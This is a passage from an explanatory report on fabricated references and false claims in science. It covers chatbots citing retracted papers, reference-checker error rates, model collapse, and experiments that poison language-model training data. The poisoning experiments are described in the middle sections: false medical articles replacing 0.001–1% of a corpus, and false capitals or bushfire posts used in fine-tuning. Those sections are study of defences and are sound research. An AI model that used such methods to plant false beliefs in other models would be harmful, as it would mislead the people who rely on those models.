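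Not all publishers treated the phrase as an error. Retraction Watch reported that Elsevier at first defended one paper, saying the phrase was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures." The publisher later issued a correction. Sleuths found these papers by searching for the phrase, which was easy because it is so strange. A false dose or an invented survival rate would be much harder to find because it would look like any other number.

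### Retracted papers in chatbot answers

A chatbot can repeat a false finding even after a journal has publicly warned about it. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini 30 times to assess the quality of each of 217 prominent papers that had been retracted or had attracted other serious concerns. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or the relevant error, and 190 of the papers received fairly high average scores.

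They also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers were positive. Some of those may be right, but the model also endorsed at least one claim that researchers had shown to be false more than a decade earlier. The model was small and cheap even when OpenAI released it in 2024, so the result is a poor guide to the leading systems of late 2026.

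AI tools that search the literature can check whether a paper has been retracted, but in 2025 many did not. For its article *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers*, MIT Technology Review asked four such tools questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Elicit used 5 of the papers in its answers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, and none of the tools mentioned the retractions.

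Consensus then added better retraction data to its search engine. About two months later, the magazine repeated the questions, and the tool cited 5 of the 21 papers, down from 18. The test was small and covered only one field, and other changes to the product may have contributed. Still, the improvement suggests that the main weakness was missing data, which a company can fix without training a new language model.

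The magazine built its questions around retracted papers, so the tools were unusually likely to find one. Most ordinary searches would return few or none. The tests therefore measure what happens when a tool encounters a retracted paper. Working out how many users are misled would also require an estimate of how often that happens in ordinary use.

### A government report and a court order

Nonexistent references have also reached documents that can affect people more directly than a journal article. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The Associated Press reported that Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book supposedly by a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford.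 He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field.

Rudge found about 20 errors, including a fabricated quotation attributed to a judge. Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee and issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of a language model. The government department said the report's recommendations were unaffected. If so, it is unclear what the references contributed. An earlier KPMG report on research integrity, also for a government, contained a made-up reference involving the founders of Retraction Watch.

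A trial judge in the US state of Georgia signed an order in a divorce dispute that the husband's lawyer had drafted. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals found that two of the cases the order relied on did not exist, which the wife's side had pointed out on appeal. The husband's lawyer had responded to the appeal with a brief in which 11 of the 15 further case citations were either nonexistent or irrelevant to the argument. The appeal judges suspected generative AI, cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

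The court caught the error because the wife had a strong reason to check and a formal way to object. Rudge had no stake in Deloitte's report and no duty to read it, and he might not have noticed an invented book attributed to someone he didn't know. Readers of a journal article are usually in his position. An opposing lawyer can also look up a case in a legal database within minutes, whereas a reader who can't find an obscure report may reasonably assume it is just hard to find.

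## Experiments on training language models with false or machine-made text

A chatbot that repeats a claim from a false paper may have found the paper through a web search, or its underlying model may have learned the claim in training. A search tool can drop a paper as soon as somebody flags it, but a model keeps what it has learned until its developers change or replace it. In experiments, small amounts of false text in training data have changed models' answers. It is less clear that ordinary errors in published papers do the same, and nobody has traced such an error from the literature into a model's training and back.

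### From a journal to a training corpus

Much of the text in a training corpus comes from the web. According to the Mozilla Foundation, Common Crawl, the public collection of web pages, deliberately does little curation, so developers have to filter it themselves. Some also collect open-access papers and convert the PDFs into plain text. Filters can remove duplicates and badly converted pages, but they don't test whether a paper's findings are true. Removing duplicates also has little effect on a false claim that fifty papers make in their own words, because all fifty stay in the corpus.

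Training corpora can include retracted papers. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, built a test from 91 retracted papers in Dolma, an open training corpus for the OLMo language models. Journals retracted these papers after 2024, so checking for retractions when assembling the corpus would not have caught them. OLMo gave exactly the right answer to about 86% of questions about the papers' claims. But Paul and colleagues had already discarded questions it couldn't answer, so this figure doesn't show how much the model had learned from the papers. For most commercial models, outsiders can't check which papers the training corpus contains.

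### Replacing a small share of medical text

In the best-known experiment on false training text, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues chose 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, about 4.5% of the documents in The Pile, a common training corpus, dealt with these topics. The researchers had a language model write false articles, replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one field with these articles, and trained new models on the altered text. These models produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful content about other medical subjects.

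The team then reduced the share of false text. At 0.001%, over 7% of answers still contained incorrect information, according to TechSpot, but this figure is hard to interpret without the rate for a model trained on the original corpus. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes a more useful comparison, in which replacing 1 million of 100 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. A starting rate of 10%, for example, would rise to about 10.5% if this is a relative increase, or to 14.8% if it is in percentage points.

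Although the share was only 0.001%, all of that text concerned one subject. It came from 2,000 short articles, which together were as long as about 100 research papers of 10,000 tokens each. In a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, the size used for Meta's Llama 2, the same share would equal about 2,000 papers of that length. Few false claims have that many papers supporting them. Greenberg found about 200 that called the amyloid claim likely or established.

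Smaller amounts might also matter, since the team still saw an effect at 0.001%. The share of the corpus may be the wrong measure. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, cites research in which deliberate attacks needed a nearly constant number of false documents. If this also holds for accidental errors, a larger corpus would offer less protection than the percentages suggest.

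Standard tests did not reveal the problem. The altered models scored about as well as the controls on five medical benchmarks, probably because few of the questions concerned the altered claims. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found something similar with a more closely matched control. They gave two copies of a model further training, one with false statements about capital cities and one with matching true statements. The copies' scores differed by only 0.31 percentage points on a general test of 14,042 questions. Both scored over 4 points below the original model, so a reader who compared only the first copy with the original would have blamed the false statements for a loss that came mainly from the extra training.

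Alber and colleagues could not undo the damage with better prompts or further training in following instructions, so they proposed checking the model's answers. Their software picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks them up in a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. NYU Langone, the hospital system where some of the researchers work, reports that the check caught 91.9% of harmful content in a simulation. This figure does not measure how often the check flags accurate statements. A genuine finding may also be too new to appear in the graph. If the graph's curators had accepted the invented trial of lorvanil, the imaginary sleep drug, the check would let the trial's false claim through.

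### False answers and the decisions based on them

Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether a model that gives a false answer acts on it. They further trained eight models on data in which 1,000 statements for each chosen country named the wrong capital, such as Berlin for France. The models then gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8–100% of cases.

The researchers then used the models' answers in a game where a fixed rule chose one of eight cities based on seven yes-or-no answers, such as whether the capital of France was among four named cities. With models trained on false statements, the rule chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true ones, partly because the rule can correct for one wrong answer. But it also chose the true capital 3.3 to 26.4 points less often, so false training caused some errors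 that did not match the false statement and that an audit for the planted falsehood alone would miss.

In a second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu used real Facebook posts that falsely claimed police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained a model on the posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, with three runs of each. They then asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. Separately, they asked how many people had been charged and compared the answers with thresholds of 50 and 100.

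| Training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests | Wrong decisions about the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 | 86 of 96 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 48 of 96 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 68 of 96 |

Only 7 of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed more than half of them. In another version of the experiment, the training text gave the correct number, 24, but described it as the number of arrests for arson. The models then claimed in 58% of answers that there had been arson arrests. A wrong description can therefore spread even when the number is right, as can happen in a miscitation.

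The model trained on neutral text also got most of the threshold decisions wrong, so the posts explain only part of those errors. The misleading text was only 100 short passages, but it made up 1.76% of the further training, well over a thousand times the smallest share that Alber and colleagues tested. False papers might make up that large a share when a developer adapts a model to a narrow subject, but they would not in a general corpus.

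### Repairing a model afterwards

A learned falsehood does not always fade as training continues. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's tests, the number of answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 after further training on text that left out the affected countries.

Training on the true statements restored the right answers to direct questions but did not always restore the right decisions in the game. When false statements had replaced the true ones, accuracy in the game after correction was 10.8%, slightly worse than choosing a city at random, compared with 88.4% for models that had the same extra training but had never received the false statements. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they often would in a real corpus, accuracy after correction was 82.7%, with no consistent gap between these models and those that had never received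 the false statements. These results come from a single model with three runs per condition.

Developers can also try to train a claim out of a model. Paul and colleagues wrote two sets of questions about the retracted papers' claims and trained OLMo to stop giving the answers to one set. With one method, exact answers fell from 88% to 45% on that set but only from 85% to 78% on the other, so the training had mostly suppressed particular wordings. Another method, used on a Llama model, reduced exact answers to 33% and 13% on the two sets, but it also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 65% to 51%.

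### How often a model has to see a claim

Models recall a fact better the more often it appears in their training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found this pattern in several languages, starting early in training. Frequent facts may also be easier to learn for other reasons, but the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) describes an experiment in which removing the documents about a fact made models worse at recalling it.

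No fixed number of repetitions ensures that a model will recall a fact. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that larger models can memorise text after fewer repetitions than smaller ones. A model may also answer a question correctly at one point in training and incorrectly later, so *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures recall as a function of how many times the model has encountered the fact.

Language models seem to learn a fact better from varied wording than from exact repetition. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a small model trained repeatedly on one statement learned to recite it but not to apply it, and eight times as much training made no difference. Training on 24 different prompts about the fact worked much better.

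Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, also found that variety mattered. They generated about 40,000 documents for each of 24 false claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Llama 3.3 70B, the model trained on these documents, usually kept asserting the plausible claims when the researchers told it that its training had included something false, and when a second model argued against them. It gave up absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, much more easily. Most fabricated studies report plausible results, so they resemble the plausible claims, though a typical fabrication would have far fewer than 40,000 documents supporting it.

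These results suggest that amplification also helps language models learn a claim. Authors who restate the claim add no evidence, but they vary its wording, and models learn best from varied wording. A model might learn little from the lorvanil trial alone, but it could learn much more from fifty introductions that mention the trial in different words, even though all of them depend on the same invented trial.

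Copying a nonexistent reference could similarly make it easier for models to learn. There is little sign of this so far, since the models that Topaz and colleagues tested seldom reproduced published fabrications. However, some of those fabrications may have appeared too recently to be in the training text.

### Whether models discount unreliable sources

A model could in principle learn to give less weight to some kinds of text. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Formality is Favored* with conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. One version might give a person's birthplace in the style of a scientific report, and another a different birthplace in the style of a social media post. After training, Llama 2 favoured the scientific version in 59% of comparisons. It favoured correct spelling over poor spelling by a similar margin.

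This preference is small, but it would help a fabricated study written in proper scientific style. Li and colleagues think models learn it because formal text tends to agree with the rest of the corpus. In another test with made-up newspapers, the model favoured the one that agreed more often with other text. A false paper that contradicts many sound ones may therefore influence a model less during training than one on a topic nobody else has studied.

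*Taken out of context* (2023) found that models could learn to follow the more reliable of two sources from training text that included examples showing which source was usually right. To discount a retracted paper in the same way, a model would have to connect the paper with its retraction, which citing papers seldom mention.

Krestnikov tested whether language models favor the truth when nothing marks the source as reliable. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the same model gave it 49%. Three smaller models did not favor the correct solution in either case. However,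 one differently constructed false rule did put the wrong answers at a slight disadvantage.

By analogy, a model might partly filter out invented references that differ from paper to paper, but not several fabricated trials that all favour the same drug. The analogy is loose, because correct solutions to mathematical problems follow shared rules, whereas no rule would let a model work out how long nurses sleep after taking lorvanil. The truth may therefore have even less of an advantage in medicine.

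Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 prominent papers that had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models labelled only 12–18% of them as retracted, and any detailed reasons they gave were usually wrong. They had learned something, since they labelled only 0.1% of unretracted papers as retracted. But each question included just the paper's title and abstract, and the models often replied that the text did not mention a retraction. A different question might have revealed more of what they had learned.

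The models were not the strongest available, and a chatbot can search for a retraction notice. But in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, the best of nine free AI tools handled only 8 of 15 retracted articles correctly.

### Model collapse in a corpus of 100 sentences

Model collapse is the decline in quality and variety that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models. In the simplest version, each new model trains only on text from the previous one. *Context Collapse* (2026) credits Shumailov and colleagues with showing in 2024 that careless use of machine-made training text could make rare events vanish from a model's output.

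In a hypothetical corpus of 100 sentences about a drug, one sentence mentions a rare side effect. A perfect model of this corpus writes 100 new sentences, each copied at random from the old ones, and these become the next corpus. The chance that none of them mentions the side effect is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Once the side effect is missing from a corpus, it can't come back, so the chance that it has disappeared rises to 53% after two rounds and about 73% after five.

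The process is not biased against the side effect. Its average share across many repeats of the experiment stays at 1%, because in some of them it becomes more common by luck. After enough rounds, copies of a single sentence fill the corpus, and each original sentence has a 1% chance of being that one. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes the same end point for language models that train only on their own output. Real models can lose variety faster, because they learn imperfectly and developers often set them to favour likely words.

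If the odd sentence is a false claim, it has the same 99% chance of eventually disappearing as the side effect. Collapse therefore tends to remove rare falsehoods along with rare truths, and a model could lose a lot of variety without learning anything false about lorvanil. The danger is greater when most of the corpus repeats the falsehood and only a few papers correct it, because repeated sampling will probably remove the rare correction.

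### Adding new text to old text

Developers don't have to discard the original text. If each round adds 100 new sentences and keeps all the earlier ones, the original sentence about the side effect never leaves the corpus. Its share still drifts, but by less each time, because 100 sentences change a large corpus less than a small one. With an original share *p*, one round of replacement gives the new share a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/100. When the corpus accumulates, the variance after any number of rounds is at most

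*p*(1 − *p*)/100 × (1/2² + 1/3² + 1/4² + …), or about 0.64 × *p*(1 − *p*)/100.

Endless rounds of accumulation therefore cause less random drift than a single round of replacement. This calculation covers only sampling error. If each model also made errors in the same direction, those errors could build up even in a growing corpus.

Research on real and simulated models mostly supports keeping the old data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in a simple statistical model when machine-made data completely replaces real data, but argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Context Collapse*, however, cites a proof that as little as 0.1% machine-made data can cause "strong" collapse.

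These results use different definitions of collapse, which makes them easier to reconcile. Strong collapse means that additional data eventually stops improving the model, though the model may still work well. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) similarly counts a model as collapsed if it performs much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data, even if it is still useful. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds that stability depends on the quality of the first model and on how the amount of training data changes.

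Models trained on a mix of real and generated data can still lose rare cases in ways that simple counts don't show. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained models on mixtures of fresh real examples and the previous model's output. In one experiment with clothing images, over a fifth of the generated images still counted as bags after six rounds, but the share showing the most typical kind of bag had fallen to 57% of its original level. In the main experiments, each mixture contained only 128 examples, and rare cases disappear much faster from small samples. A medical corpus could similarly keep the same number of texts about a rare disease while those texts increasingly left out its most characteristic symptoms, but this experiment did not involve text.

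It is hard to tell whether collapse has affected the models people use. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative industries, says the evidence on recent releases was mixed as of mid-2026 and notes that most companies don't disclose how much machine-made text they filter out.

Accumulation also doesn't remove particular falsehoods. A developer who keeps all the old text to preserve its variety also keeps the retracted papers in it, unless someone removes them.

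### Has anyone observed the whole loop?

Warnings about a feedback loop often rest on argument. *Generative artificial intelligence in the publishing industry*, for example, describes a test in which ChatGPT invented citations and then quotes a warning about a "vicious feedback cycle", but gives no evidence that those citations reached another model. Many of the individual steps are plausible or well supported, including the last, as some authors in the *GhostCite* survey admitted to citing AI suggestions without reading them. But researchers have not traced a single false claim through the whole loop.

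Paul and colleagues mention bixonimania as an example of the false knowledge that models can retain, but Perplexity almost certainly found the first preprint through a web search. The case therefore does not show that a model learned a falsehood from its training data. A falsehood can return to the literature through a search tool without entering a training corpus.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is the closest example of an error passing from papers into a language model and back into papers. It existed in badly scanned articles, GPT-3 reproduced it, and it became more common in papers during the 2020s. When Snoswell and colleagues tested a later version, GPT-3.5, the phrase was 2.2 times as likely as the next most likely continuation. But nobody has confirmed that the model learned the phrase from the scans, or that any particular paper took it from a model.

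Even if models did put the phrase into new papers, a loop would also require those papers to make later models more likely to produce it. GPT-3 had learned the phrase before most of those papers appeared, so its persistence in later models could come entirely from the original scans. Finding out whether the new papers strengthened the error would require comparing models trained with and without them. Researchers could do this for a chosen false claim with an open corpus such as Dolma. They would train one model on the full corpus and another on a copy without the recent papers that repeat the claim, then compare the models' answers.

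## Tests of automated checks on references and manuscripts

Software can catch nonexistent references before publication, and some programs miss very few. These programs also flag many real references, so someone has to check each flag. This may take the author a few minutes for one manuscript, but it is a huge job across millions of papers. Miscitations and fabricated studies are harder to detect, and there is little evidence on how well software finds them.

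### How a reference checker works

A checker first has to find the reference list and split it into entries, which is hard with a PDF. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* recovered no references from 16 of its 50 papers. In other papers, missing spaces joined identifiers to the text that followed. Of the 154 references it had classified as broken links, 116 had extra text attached to the DOI and 33 had a DOI that was cut short.

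The checker then sorts each entry into title, authors, year and other fields. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes a checker called CiteTracer and compares several ways of doing this. Fixed rules extracted the authors correctly in 85.6% of entries. Having a language model reread the text raised this to 98.2%, but about one entry in 55 could still produce a false mismatch.

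The next step is to search for each cited work. CheckIfExist, a free tool by Abbonato (2026), searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. CiteTracer first checks its store of verified references, then follows any link in the entry, queries eight scholarly sources and finally searches the web. These sources miss some real works. A database may also refuse automated requests, so a careful checker reports "not checked" separately from "not found".

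If the search finds a similar record, the checker compares the fields. The corrected version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* treated titles as matches if they were at least 85% similar and as partial matches if they were between 50% and 85% similar. This first pass flagged 49 references as possible fabrications, but only 5 of them were fabricated. Another 8 fabrications were among the partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works.

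Comparing authors helps only if the search finds the right record. Nine of the 13 fabrications combined parts of real publications, and an automatic author comparison flagged two of these. Five of the nine had titles so altered that the search didn't find the real work. Two carried the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so a check of the identifier alone would have passed them.

*Hallucination Detector* (2026) had more success checking authors. Most of the fabrications it caught had plausible titles but authors who matched no real paper. However, its test contained only fabricated references, so it doesn't measure how often the method would flag a real one.

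The last step is to send doubtful cases to a person. To identify them, *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) labelled citations "existing", "fabricated" or, for scores in between, "unresolved". The "existing" label was right 97% of the time and "fabricated" 88%, but "unresolved" was right only 43% of the time.

Manual checks can't settle every case either. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe how Nature's news team checked the 100 most suspicious of more than 4,000 publications that a company had screened. The team followed each link, searched the web and looked through the cited journal's archive. In 65 publications, at least one reference pointed to a work that didn't seem to exist. In 22, the suspicious references were real. In the other 13, the team couldn't tell, partly because some cited regional journals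 in other languages.

### Error rates on test sets

In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr compared five free checkers on 104 references they had verified by hand. Seventy-one were sound, and 33 had problems ranging from wrong identifiers to works the pair couldn't find.

| Checker | Sound references flagged | Problem references missed |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 36 of 71 (51%) | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| CheckIfExist | 34 of 71 (48%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |
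| Hallucinator | 28 of 71 (39%) | 4 of 33 (12%) |
| HalRef | 53 of 71 (75%) | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 20 of 71 (28%) | 15 of 33 (45%) |

HalRef flagged 75% of the sound references and 73% of the problem ones, so in this test its flags were no better than chance. But the test was small, with references from only three documents, one of which supplied 26 of the 33 problem references.

These false-positive rates, the shares of sound references that a checker wrongly flags, probably include mild warnings. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) ran their own tool, RefChecker, on accepted papers from four computer science conferences. After a second web search, they counted only nonexistent works and substantial author mismatches, and usually found these problems in fewer than 1% of references. That share would have been far higher if half of all sound references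 had failed this stricter test.

In a larger test, Li and colleagues used 2,450 references and altered one field in about half of them. The table shows the results when each system read the references from PDFs.

| System | Sound references called hallucinated | Altered references not called hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| CiteTracer | 6.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.9% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.0% | 20.1% |
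| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% | 42.2% |
| Hallucinator | 17.1% | 73.5% |
| GPTZero | 37.2% | 32.5% |

Hallucinator missed 12% of the problem references in the first test and 74% in this one, probably mainly because it checks a reference by title and authors, and about two thirds of the altered references had only a wrong year, journal, identifier or similar detail. It flagged 3% of sound references when it read them from BibTeX records instead of PDFs, which suggests that most of its false alarms came from errors in extracting references from the PDFs.

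Wholly invented references are easier to catch than a wrong year. Li and colleagues also tested CiteTracer on 957 references conference organisers had already judged to be fabricated. It labelled 929 as hallucinated and marked the other 28 for manual inspection. The set contained no sound references, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. It also left out any fabrications the organisers had missed.

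General-purpose chatbots may be getting better at checking references. GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of the legitimate references in an earlier test described in The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*, while GPT-5.5 flagged about 5% in the test by Li and colleagues. But the two tests used different references and instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

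### Letting a model correct its own references

A model can also check its references before a user sees them. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested this in April with web addresses instead of bibliographic entries. Their tool tries to open each address. If the page is missing, the tool looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. If it finds none, the address probably never existed.

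Three models answered 435 expert questions and could use the tool to replace bad links. The share of links that didn't work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The exact improvement is uncertain because the paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were probably invented, which should be impossible if only 0.6% failed.

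The tool couldn't classify another 10–20% of links, often because a website blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 89% were live or blocked. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept producing the same bad links, and 7.5% of its final links didn't work.

Whether models search and revise in separate steps also matters. In Rao and Callison-Burch's companion study of BibTeX entries, models introduced new errors at a rate of 0.8% when they searched first and revised their entries in a separate step, compared with 4.8% when they did both at once.

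### Why most flags can be false

Even a very accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms if fabrications are rare. The Lancet audit found about 4,000 fabricated references among 97 million. A checker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 97,000 of the others. Even if it also caught all 4,000 fabrications, only about 4% of its 101,000 flags would be right. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.004%.

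In general, if a share *r* of references is fabricated, and a checker catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of its flags that are right is

*rs* / (*rs* + *f*(1 − *r*)).

The table assumes that the checker catches every fabrication. The first row uses the Lancet rate, and the other two use estimates by Zhao and colleagues.

| References checked | Share fabricated | Flags that are right if *f* = 0.1% | If *f* = 1% | If *f* = 3% |
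|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet audit | 0.004% | 4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| PMC papers, August 2025 | 0.27% | 73% | 21% | 8% |
| Manuscripts that arXiv rejected | 2.2% | 96% | 69% | 43% |

The same checker is therefore far more useful on a batch of suspicious manuscripts than on the whole literature. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 林 (2026) interviewed Maxim Topaz, who led the Lancet audit, for a Chinese business newspaper. Topaz said that false alarms had been the hardest technical problem. His team added several layers of checks, had people validate the results, and reached 91% accuracy. That figure must apply to the sample that people checked, because a 9% error rate across 97 million references would mean almost 9 million mistakes.

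### The same sum for one manuscript

An author checking one manuscript has a much smaller task. With 50 references and a false-positive rate of 3%, the author can expect one or two false alarms. Each takes perhaps three minutes to settle, since the author should know where the reference came from and may have the PDF. At 51%, RefChecker's rate in the small test, the author would get about 25 false alarms and spend over an hour settling them.

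If a publisher's staff had to check the flagged references in 10,000 manuscripts, the 3% false-alarm rate would give them about 15,000 false alarms and 750 hours of work. Shared among the authors, that is under five minutes each. A publisher could not safely skip this check and reject every flagged manuscript, because a manuscript with 50 sound references would still have a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of at least one false alarm.

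Sending flags to authors works only if they respond. In the *GhostCite* survey, 44.4% of researchers chose an option that meant taking no action on a suspicious reference. A journal might get better results by requiring a working link or a copy of the first page for each flagged work.

The check itself costs very little. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one conference-wide scan at about four cents per paper.

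### How a citation-only entry can pass a false reference

A checker that accepts any Google Scholar record would pass the invented lorvanil article by Halvorsen and Ito once an earlier false citation had given it a citation-only entry. According to Badalova and Mayr, the Lancet audit also used Google Scholar to confirm titles, so, like Zhao and colleagues' audit, it could have missed copied references. A checker that stores the references it has accepted, as CiteTracer does, could also repeat a mistake in every later manuscript. Requiring a publisher's page, a library copy or some other evidence besides citations would catch these false references, but it would also flag genuine old reports that appear in Google Scholar only because other works cite them.

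False references may acquire real identifiers in a similar way. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) noted that few journals ask authors for PubMed numbers. The reader suspected that publishers' or PMC's software had matched some invented references to the closest real paper and attached its number. Nobody appears to have tested this, but if it is right, a working identifier may show only that software found a similar paper.

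### Finding miscitations

To catch a miscitation, a program has to get the full text of the cited work, find the relevant passage and judge whether it supports the claim. Getting the text is often the first obstacle. Rao and Callison-Burch's tool could not fetch even the bibliographic record for about half of the medical papers they tried, mostly because of paywalls.

Like BibAgent, LAGMiD is an attempt to automate miscitation checks, but it also uses the surrounding citation network. In *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reason about chains of citations, then trained a smaller, cheaper model to imitate it. They report that LAGMiD beat earlier methods on three benchmarks. But repeated miscitations in the network, like those Greenberg traced, could mislead such a system.

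False alarms are a smaller problem here because miscitations are more common. If a tenth of citations were miscitations, and a checker caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, about 64% of its flags would be right. Each flag takes longer to settle, though, because someone has to read the cited paper, and experts may disagree about whether it supports the claim. Automated judges can also disagree, as the two language models that Jeong used did.

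### Finding fabricated studies

Screening tools for fabricated studies mostly look for traces of how the studies were made. Chemistry World's *Springer Nature launches new tool to spot awkward, tortured phrases* describes one that looks for odd wording, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". Such phrases can come from software that rewords text to hide plagiarism. Language models write fluently, so this check is likely to miss papers they wrote from scratch.

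Springer Nature also uses a tool that looks for duplicated pictures of gels and blots, two common laboratory tests. The Decoder reports that the publisher's detector of AI-written text had identified hundreds of fake papers before publication, but that the publisher had not explained how it works. Knowledgespeak reports that the publisher's AI tools found manipulated images, fake references, fabricated text or other issues in about 25,000 papers. Without the number of false alarms and missed fabrications, these totals don't show how accurate the tools are.

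*AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge* (Lacsina) reports that a screening tool found signs linked to paper mills in 250,000 cancer studies. These signs do not prove fraud. For example, if 5% of a million papers came from mills, and a tool caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, about half of the flagged papers would not have come from mills.

Checking a paper's numbers can provide stronger evidence. Suppose a paper says that 28 nurses on lorvanil woke an average of 3.45 times in one night. The total number of awakenings must be a whole number, but 96 divided by 28 is 3.43 and 97 divided by 28 is 3.46. No total gives 3.45, so the paper contains either a mistake or a made-up number.

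Another check compares the treatment groups at the start of a trial. Random allocation usually leaves some differences between them. If ten unrelated traits all gave p-values above 0.8, the groups would be suspiciously alike, since this would happen by chance about once in ten million trials. Real traits such as weight and blood pressure are related, so the actual probability is higher.

Trial-integrity checklists combine arithmetic checks with questions about ethics approval, registration and how quickly the researchers recruited patients. A fabricator could pass the arithmetic checks by having a language model generate a full set of patient records and then calculating the averages from them. Evidence from outside the paper, such as hospital records, would be harder to fake.

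### What publishers and conferences do with a failed check

Several publishers now screen reference lists at submission. IOP Publishing uses a commercial checker for all the journals it owns. Frontiers built its own checker and told Naddaf and Quill that about 5% of manuscripts show a possible problem with references, though some turn out to be fine. Springer Nature launched another tool in April 2025 that looks for irrelevant references. Staff manually check the submissions it flags, according to *New research integrity AI tool added to Springer Nature’s growing portfolio* (2025).

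| Organisation | Response to nonexistent references in a submission |
|---|---|
| Springer Nature | Withdraws the submission |
| Taylor & Francis | Returns it to the author, and usually rejects it if more than a small share of references are affected |
| Sage | Rejects it or asks for a revision |
| Wiley | May ask the author to clarify minor issues |
| The Lancet | Rejects it, even after an initial acceptance |
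| ICLR 2026 | Rejected the paper |
| arXiv | May suspend the authors for a year |

Individual editors can be stricter. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a politics journal published by Taylor & Francis, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She doesn't let those authors resubmit the work. Sabine Kleinert of The Lancet said in an interview (林, 2026, *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*) that current tools can't always identify convincing AI-generated references, so editors examine doubtful ones themselves.

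GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and still left 9,000 for people to check. The flagged references appeared in about 1,000 manuscripts, and Li and colleagues list 647 that the organisers rejected. GPTZero flagged about 1.3% of all the references, so its false-positive rate at this stage can't have been above roughly that figure. In the test by Li and colleagues, it had flagged 37% of sound references. The rates may differ because GPTZero used another version for ICLR or sent only the worst cases to reviewers.

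Some conferences check again after acceptance. According to Badalova and Mayr, the organisers of ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing, found references to nonexistent work in the final versions of more than 100 accepted papers.

### arXiv's one-year suspension

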